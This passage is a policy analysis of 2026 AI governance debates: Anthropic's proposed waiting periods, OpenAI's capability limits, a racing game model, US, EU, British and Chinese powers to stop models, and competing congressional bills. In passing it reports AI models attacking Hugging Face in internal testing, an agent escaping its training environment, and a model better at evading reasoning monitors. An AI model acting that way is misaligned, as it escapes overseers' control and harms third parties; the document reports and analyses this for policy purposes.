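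These rules would reach much further into a company than most of the proposals of 2023, because they would cover internal use as well as releases. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wanted to let American states pass stricter rules and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law.

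He suggested an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted its own, shorter waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

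That exception makes sense, because it gives safety research a two-week head start with the best tool. But somebody has to decide what counts as safety research. If engineers teach a model to follow long instructions more reliably, they make it both safer and better at assisting research. Embedded evaluators could review such cases, although some of their judgements would be debatable.

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment and security, and was moving over 100 more, according to Parekh. It had found and fixed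 more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of how much ground Anthropic might lose to competitors, but not of how much the delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI.

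### How much time a waiting period buys

A company that cannot use its newest model for research carries on with the previous one. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old model would take 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays research by ten days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait delays it by 30 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps research only a little, and a much larger effect if self-improvement speeds up sharply.

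The wait also limits how often the cycle can repeat. A 60-day wait would let a company put a new generation to work on its successor at most about six times a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26 times, which would hardly constrain anyone today.

Two analyses use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate the total effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

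| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. He also made the generous assumption that the 60-to-90-day wait covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might therefore avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the agency counted the steps together.

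Even the generous figures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Delaying pretraining for six weeks gains even less time, because research continues in the meantime. In Lifland's modelling, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

Some critics think the whole approach is inadequate. In September, Häggström compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei to be proposing about 50 km/h, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes this comparison and, after reading the second essay, changes the 50 to 85. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay.

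Lifland is friendlier to the essay but also wants far more than it proposes. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. Inspectors can measure computing power, but risk assessment is so immature that experts will disagree about whether a given model is safe enough. One weakness of such a limit is that companies keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

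Amodei and these critics mainly disagree about how hard alignment is. A few months matter a lot if another year of careful work would probably be enough, but make little difference if it will take many years, as Lifland believes. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits relative to people

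Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should give people as much power as possible over their own lives. That belief is their reason both for building AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

They propose two principles, according to Constantin. The first is that the limit can rise over time as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. Tying the limit to people's abilities is unusual. A doctor with a good AI assistant can check more difficult work than a doctor without one, so people might be able to supervise a level of AI in five years that they can't supervise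 today.

The first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down while it works, so they may miss an attack if the model can plan it without writing anything revealing. When OpenAI released Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that it was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI has not said where the threshold lies, so nobody can tell whether Astra would have passed.

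OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of text, so progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in general.

Suppose a model reads three words in a row and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

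perplexity = (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

A shared number like this is useful because it does not depend on choosing the right exam questions, and a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone uses the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of the measures the industry needs. He also thanks OpenAI for publishing its scores, which help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

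But perplexity doesn't capture abilities that a model gains through later training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, so both would get the same score if only the underlying model were tested, although R1 was much better at difficult problems. Scores are also comparable only if every company tests on the same text and none of it was in the training data. Perplexity is also a poor measure of human ability, which is not mainly the ability to guess the next word. To set a limit relative to people, someone would still have to test what people can understand and supervise.

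OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify a number for the first limit, who would check that laboratories comply, or a penalty if they don't. Amodei's is more definite, with a suggested waiting period, evaluators and a government that can block a model. OpenAI may have wanted to start a discussion before settling the details, but until someone settles them, a laboratory can support the principle without changing what it does.

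In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. In 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future. The statements do not quite contradict each other, because a company can refuse to build superintelligence without being able to prevent others from building it.

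### Altman on control by a few

Altman also warned throughout 2026 against leaving AI to a small group. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, contrasted a future in which a few hold power with one in which power is widely spread. In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposed concentrating power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". On August 23, Altman told a podcast that the right approach was for people "to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* says listeners took the remarks as a reference to Amodei.

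Amodei has said something similar about his own industry. In January he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he called it awkward for the head of an AI company to say so, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). AI companies own the data centres, know most about the models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. So both men acknowledge the danger that critics of containment have described since 2023, and their own companies are part of it.

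Altman's warnings are hard to reconcile with his November proposal. If three or four laboratories agree on how capable AI may become, those few companies have decided for everyone else. OpenAI answers that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but has not proposed how it would do so. OpenAI also values competition as a protection against concentrated power, and an agreement to limit capabilities would restrict competition where the laboratories compete most.

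In an interview on November 18, Altman said control could pass to AI accidentally or deliberately. He and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### Leaders who object or want something else

Jensen Huang thinks that a laboratory that cannot control its AI should not release it. This rule is simple and leaves the decision with each laboratory, so rivals would not have to agree on a common limit. But it covers only releases, while the Hugging Face incident came out of internal testing, and it relies on the developer to notice and admit that it has lost control. Huang and Amodei have also disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh, who notes that Huang was to appear before the Senate Banking Committee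 on December 3. Amodei wants tighter export controls. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that laboratories use to train and run their models, so it would lose sales from a slowdown or from stricter controls, though this does not make him wrong.

Yann LeCun has argued that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared their intelligence to a cat's, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried in June. If he is right, the laboratories are negotiating how fast to approach a level of intelligence that their technology cannot reach. METR's finding that AI already helps to speed up AI development is some evidence against his view, though faster progress might still end below human level. Part of Amodei's argument holds even if LeCun is right, because agents do not need human-level intelligence to attack other people's computers.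 LeCun has left Meta to found a company that works on a different kind of AI, so he also has a commercial interest in being right.

Mark Zuckerberg, who had argued for open weights in 2024, wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to use for their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that would direct such systems centrally. He worried more about who is in charge than about how fast AI improves. In the same text, however, he became more cautious about open-sourcing. If Meta keeps its best model on its own servers, it keeps control of the personal assistant it gives people.

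European and Chinese developers of open-weight models set out their main objections before the events of 2026. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, argued for regulating the safety of AI products and against special rules for the underlying models. He was defending young companies like his own against costs that larger rivals could bear more easily. His approach works for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it does not cover a model that does harm during testing, before it is part of any product.

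Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the advantage a company gains by keeping its technology closed is temporary, and that DeepSeek would stay open. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, which suggests he was right that the advantage is temporary. Liang also saw openness as a way to attract talented people and earn respect. He said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If the United States combined a slowdown with tighter export controls, it would look to him a lot like an attempt to stay ahead.

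Musk and Hassabis both support slowing down, but their companies are still competing to develop AI. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year. Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Google has kept building more capable models since. Each could argue that one company would achieve nothing by withdrawing alone, which is also why their September agreement committed them to little.

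### The positions side by side

A dash in the table means the statements described above do not settle the point. Suleyman's position in the table is based on both his 2025 essay and his remarks in November 2026.

| Leader | What should be limited | Who decides | How it is enforced | Open weights | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (September and November 2026) | The growth of frontier capabilities, and the use of new models to build the next | Government, informed by outside evaluators | Compulsory tests, a waiting period, power to block training and release | Anthropic keeps Claude's weights closed | Safety talks, with tighter export controls |
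| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI (November 2026) | Capability relative to people | Laboratories by agreement; in the end, society | Proof of safeguards before each threshold; no enforcer named | OpenAI has published some models but not its best | Altman wants countries to share standards |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI (2025 and 2026) | AI that people cannot contain and align | Developers and governments | Microsoft's own code of conduct | – | – |
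| Elon Musk, xAI (September 2026) | The pace of development | – | – | xAI has published older models | – |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (September 2026) | The pace of development | – | – | Google publishes smaller models and keeps its best closed | – |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (2026) | The release of AI that its developer cannot control | Each laboratory | – | In favour | Opposes Amodei on export controls |
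| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2024 and 2025) | Which models Meta publishes | Each company | The company's own judgement | In favour in 2024, more selective in 2025 | Closing models would not keep them from China |
| Yann LeCun (2023 and 2026) | Very little | Many developers, so that no few control AI | – | In favour | – |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral (2023) | Unsafe products | Regulators | Product safety law | In favour | – |
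| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek (2024) | – | – | – | In favour | Chip restrictions hold DeepSeek back |

Commercial interest predicts these positions fairly well, since the people who most want limits mostly run companies that sell access to closed models, and those who object mostly publish model weights or sell chips. It predicts Altman and Amodei's fears about their own companies less well, and it does not explain why more than a thousand employees wanted to slow the work they are paid to do.

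### Whether a voluntary slowdown can hold

Some people doubt that the slowdown is mainly about safety. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Fudan University's article points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its June call for a pause. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. A leading company would also benefit if its rivals had to slow down.

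On the other hand, Anthropic delayed its own training when nobody else had promised to. OpenAI also paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had got out of its training environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". These actions are better evidence than essays, but they are small. The Straits Times sees investor pressure in the gap between the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and the 14 days Anthropic adopted. Amodei describes his company's steps as experiments that it may change.

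A simple example shows why companies that sincerely want to slow down may not. Suppose two companies compete for a lead worth $100 billion. If both pace themselves or both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning is 80%. The risk of a disaster that would cost each company $200 billion is 2% if both pace themselves, 6% if one races and 10% if both do. The table gives one company's expected result in billions of dollars.

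| | The other company paces itself | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces itself | 46 | 8 |
| It races | 68 | 30 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and end up with 30 each, when slowing down together would have given them 46 each. OpenAI says it wants shared rules for essentially this reason, so that cautious laboratories are not left behind.

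Suppose evaluators inside each company would discover cheating within weeks, so the rival could respond and the cheater's chance of winning would rise only to 55%. Racing against a company that paces itself would then bring in 43, less than the 46 from both pacing. Pacing alone against a racer would bring in 33, more than the 30 from both racing. Neither company would then have a reason to cheat. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why embedded evaluators are probably the most important part of Amodei's plan, even though they do not slow development themselves.

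The example leaves out the harm to everyone else, which could far exceed $200 billion in a real catastrophe. Liability makes a company take more of that harm into account, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Mowshowitz therefore considers liability vital but insufficient, and Amodei wants it alongside regulation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

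Even a binding American rule would not cover every competitor. Parekh reports that Amodei believes the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a 60-day wait that delays superintelligence by about four months would use a third to two-thirds of that lead. They might also slow down to the extent that they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

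The length of a slowdown largely determines who has to agree to it. American companies could probably manage a few weeks by themselves, as Anthropic has done. A slowdown of a few months would need rules for all of them, because a company that slowed down alone could fall behind the others. A slowdown of many years, which Lifland considers necessary, would need China's agreement and a way for each country to check what the other's laboratories are doing.

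## Autumn 2026: governments and the public on who should decide

No US agency can deny approval to a new AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can to a new drug. The US government did get two models switched off in June 2026, but it had to use export controls, which Congress designed for other purposes. Other governments have written rules specifically for AI, but most of these require companies to test, report or publish, and fewer let officials withdraw a model.

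### Who can stop a deployment today

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before they send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals in the United States. This power was enough to take Fable 5 away from everyone only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest. The supply chain laws that Pete Hegseth used against the company exclude a supplier from government work but do not restrict the products it offers to the public.

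Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before a full public release (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). Taking part is voluntary, so the order gives officials a chance to find dangers but no power to act on them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a release. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, now wants something stronger. In September, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named the people who would carry out an order that includes work on a "kill switch". He released recommendations on November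 18, but they are not law, and California has no such switch for now. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) covered the recommendations the next day.

The European Union has the clearest power over models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules. National authorities can also order a dangerous AI system, such as a hiring tool, off the market.

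Britain relies mostly on regulators for particular fields. The medicines regulator can act against unsafe diagnostic software. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block a service that breaks the rules on harmful content. AISI has tested many of the most capable models, but it is a research body and cannot order a company to withdraw one.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register. Authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules and does not correct the problem. But the measures cover services offered to the public within China and exempt research and development, so they do not clearly apply to a company that posts model weights online for people abroad to download.

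| | Power to stop a model or service | Duties to test, report or publish |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Export controls, which were not written for this purpose | Voluntary review before release |
| California | None yet | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| European Union | The Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines; national authorities can remove dangerous systems | Testing, documentation and incident reports for the most capable models |
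| Britain | Regulators within their own fields | Testing by AISI, without a power to block |
| China | Authorities can suspend public services | Security assessment and registration |

Most of these powers apply only once a company offers a model to others. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before that point.

### The main bill in Congress

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed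 it. On July 23 the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require approval before each release. A company would still decide when to deploy, and the government could interrupt it. The process would work like this:

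1. The Commerce Department licenses independent evaluators, who must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The largest developers have to hire one and give it continuing access.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without such a report.
3. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
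4. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
5. A final order needs a written finding, lasts up to 90 days, and can be renewed only if the Secretary makes a new finding on the current facts.
6. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

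A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. California's definition, reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, uses the same two numbers. Neither definition sets a minimum probability, so officials and judges would have to decide whether a 2% chance of a disaster is "material".

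The bill would require companies to report problems well short of a catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four triggers for an incident report require no harm. It interprets "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report the July incident. The commentary also notes that the government could see a lot but act only on very large dangers.

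An order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer and people who knowingly act together with the developer. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. For an open-weight model, the Secretary would therefore have to act before publication, when the evidence of danger is usually weakest.

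### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it turned proposals Anthropic had been making since June into legislative text. The spokesperson called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page text with an empty findings section, three possible titles and blanks for the penalties.

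| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who evaluates | Evaluators whom the Commerce Department has licensed | Evaluators who register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may, if payment does not depend on the result |
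| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if the department petitions it |
| Standard of proof | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing; courts then largely defer | The department must persuade the court, which decides "without deference" |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| State laws | Overrides rules on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds of rules, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

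Anthropic's draft is broader in one respect, because its compute threshold is ten times lower. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 would fall under Anthropic's draft but not the FRONTIER Act, and most of the Chinese open-weight models Epoch examined up to January 2026 would have fallen under neither. The House bill also lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, even though a given ability keeps requiring less computing power.

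Both texts would let states protect children and apply general laws, such as civil rights laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws the House bill targets, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. States would lose the power to write such rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the new federal rules.

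### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates expected Anthropic, which campaigns for regulation, to ask for more than Congress was already considering. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the company's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Calvin noted that the draft tells the court to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but does not mention the harm from leaving the model alone.

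Suppose a suspension would cost a developer and its customers $300 million, and the model has a 5% chance of helping to cause $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so suspending the model is worthwhile. A judge who weighed only the harms on the draft's list would count the $300 million loss but not the danger. Most judges would surely consider the danger too, since the petition would be mostly about it, but a law on catastrophic risk should require them to.

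Hashim also objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he considers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than those in the House bill.

Anthropic was soon "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal affairs team, replied that it had shared the text with only a few congressional offices, which had wanted to see its ideas in legislative form, and that the text left out some things the company wanted in law. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable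 and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are telling Congress what they would settle for. On December 7 Dario Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

By then Amodei had published principles that took the opposite position on the most disputed matters. He would let a government agency block training as well as release, and treat federal law mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. Parekh thinks Amodei's principles come close to requiring a licence to train. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

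The critics are right about the evaluators. The demand for a court's involvement is easier to defend, because Anthropic wrote the draft after the government had blacklisted the company and a judge had ruled part of the blacklisting unlawful. Hashim and Mowshowitz both think this experience shaped the draft. A company that fears a vindictive government has good reason to want a judge involved before the government takes its product off the market.

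The House bill offers less protection here than it seems to. Its emergency powers would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give another reason, such as ordinary national security, and use another law. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge looking at the evidence. Requiring a court hearing within a week of the order would prevent that.

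### The White House

Trump's public position changed several times in the autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. About two weeks later he hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. Under the accord, the industry would in effect police itself, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

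On October 4 Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for the technology). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. In his announcement, Trump spoke of keeping America in the lead, protecting Americans' interests and consulting companies, consumers and religious groups, but he did not mention any power to stop a model.

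In early November Trump told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements are consistent with each other if "guardrails" means voluntary promises by companies. They are less consistent with the export order in June, one of the most drastic steps the administration could have taken against a single company. A government that rejects general rules can still intervene, but companies then cannot know in advance what will lead it to do so.

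### The new Congress and the G20

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January, Parekh reports. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, and some senators want a special committee on AI. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the old Congress ends, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Trump can veto bills passed by the new Congress, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. That matters particularly for a bill that limits the president's power to act against AI companies. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, but that is far short of two-thirds support in Congress. State laws don't need Trump's signature, and Parekh expects states to keep passing them, as they did after Trump signed an order in late 2025 to curtail their AI rules.

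Britain has proposed an agreement among the G20, a group of major economies. The G20's main attraction is that it includes both the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors or courts, so each government would have to enforce any agreement on its own companies. Trump's remark about robust regulation makes strict terms unlikely. Governments could more easily agree to report serious incidents to one another, which would warn them of dangers they now learn about from the press.

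### What the surveys asked

An AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in each, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

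Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An international rule that reflects American worries might therefore have less support in countries that expect to gain from AI.

The survey questions were about the speed of AI, worry and general attitudes, so the results don't establish support for regulation. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a federal agency to approve each model, or may trust the federal government even less than the companies. The category "somewhat or very concerned" also combines people who are deeply worried about extinction with people who would mention it only if a pollster asked.

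A poll about who should decide would have to describe a specific decision. It could say that a company has finished a model which doctors would find useful but which testers say could help hackers, and ask who should decide on its release: the company, a government agency, a court, an international body or a panel of ordinary citizens. It should also ask whether people would still choose the same body if its approval took six months, or if the politicians they like least appointed its head, because support for regulators may well depend on who is in power.

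Governors who had promised tougher rules on data centres won in several states, according to Parekh, but these elections are not a substitute for such a poll, because a voter may object to a data centre over electricity prices or noise and have no opinion about releasing a model.

### Comparing the possible decision-makers

| | Knowledge of the model | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
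| Companies | Best | Poor: they profit from release | To shareholders, and to courts after harm | Hours |
| Regulators | Good, if they have access | From industry, with good rules; often not from the government | To ministers and legislatures | Hours to months |
| Courts | Poor without expert witnesses | Usually the best | Published reasons and appeals | Days to years |
| International bodies | Depends on what states share | From any one company, but not from powerful states | Weak and indirect | Usually years |
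| Public assemblies | Poor at first, better after hearing experts | Good, if members are chosen at random | They speak for the public but cannot be voted out | Months |

The speeds in the table match the events of 2026. OpenAI restricted Astra within a day and the Commerce Department had Fable 5 switched off within hours, while a California court needed almost six months to rule fully on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The UN talks on autonomous weapons had still not produced a treaty after 12 years.

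The fastest decisions were not necessarily good, as the unexplained order against Anthropic showed. Companies also know less than they could. For example, OpenAI took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that is short of time and eager to use a model may not examine it closely.

Public assemblies are a good choice for questions of value, though an unlikely one for emergencies. Ireland asked an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair to consider abortion. They heard evidence over five weekends and then made recommendations, and voters changed the constitution in 2018. A similar group could consider how much risk of a cyberattack people should accept in exchange for better medical research, or who should get a restricted model first. Its members would not need to know how to test a model, because others could apply their answer.

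No single body does well on all four criteria, but several bodies can share the work. A legislature, perhaps advised by an assembly, could set the thresholds. Technical evaluators would test models against them, a regulator could immediately impose a short suspension, and a court would then decide whether it should continue. International bodies would be most useful for agreeing on common tests and passing on warnings, tasks that do not require action within hours.

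All of this depends on whether evaluators have access. In October 2026 the magazine *Noema* published an argument that oversight should not depend on the industry's permission. Much of it still does. Companies choose whether to submit models for review under Trump's order, they signed the White House accord voluntarily, and Anthropic invited METR to assess it. A company that grants access can also withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when the findings are about to cost it money.

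A right of access would protect evaluators whose findings a company dislikes. Voluntary access has still been useful, for example in AISI's tests, and a hostile company can make inspections very difficult while technically obeying the law. The FRONTIER Act would create a right of access for the largest developers, although each developer would still choose its evaluator from the licensed ones and pay for the work. If the regulator assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on the whole industry, a company could not choose a lenient one.
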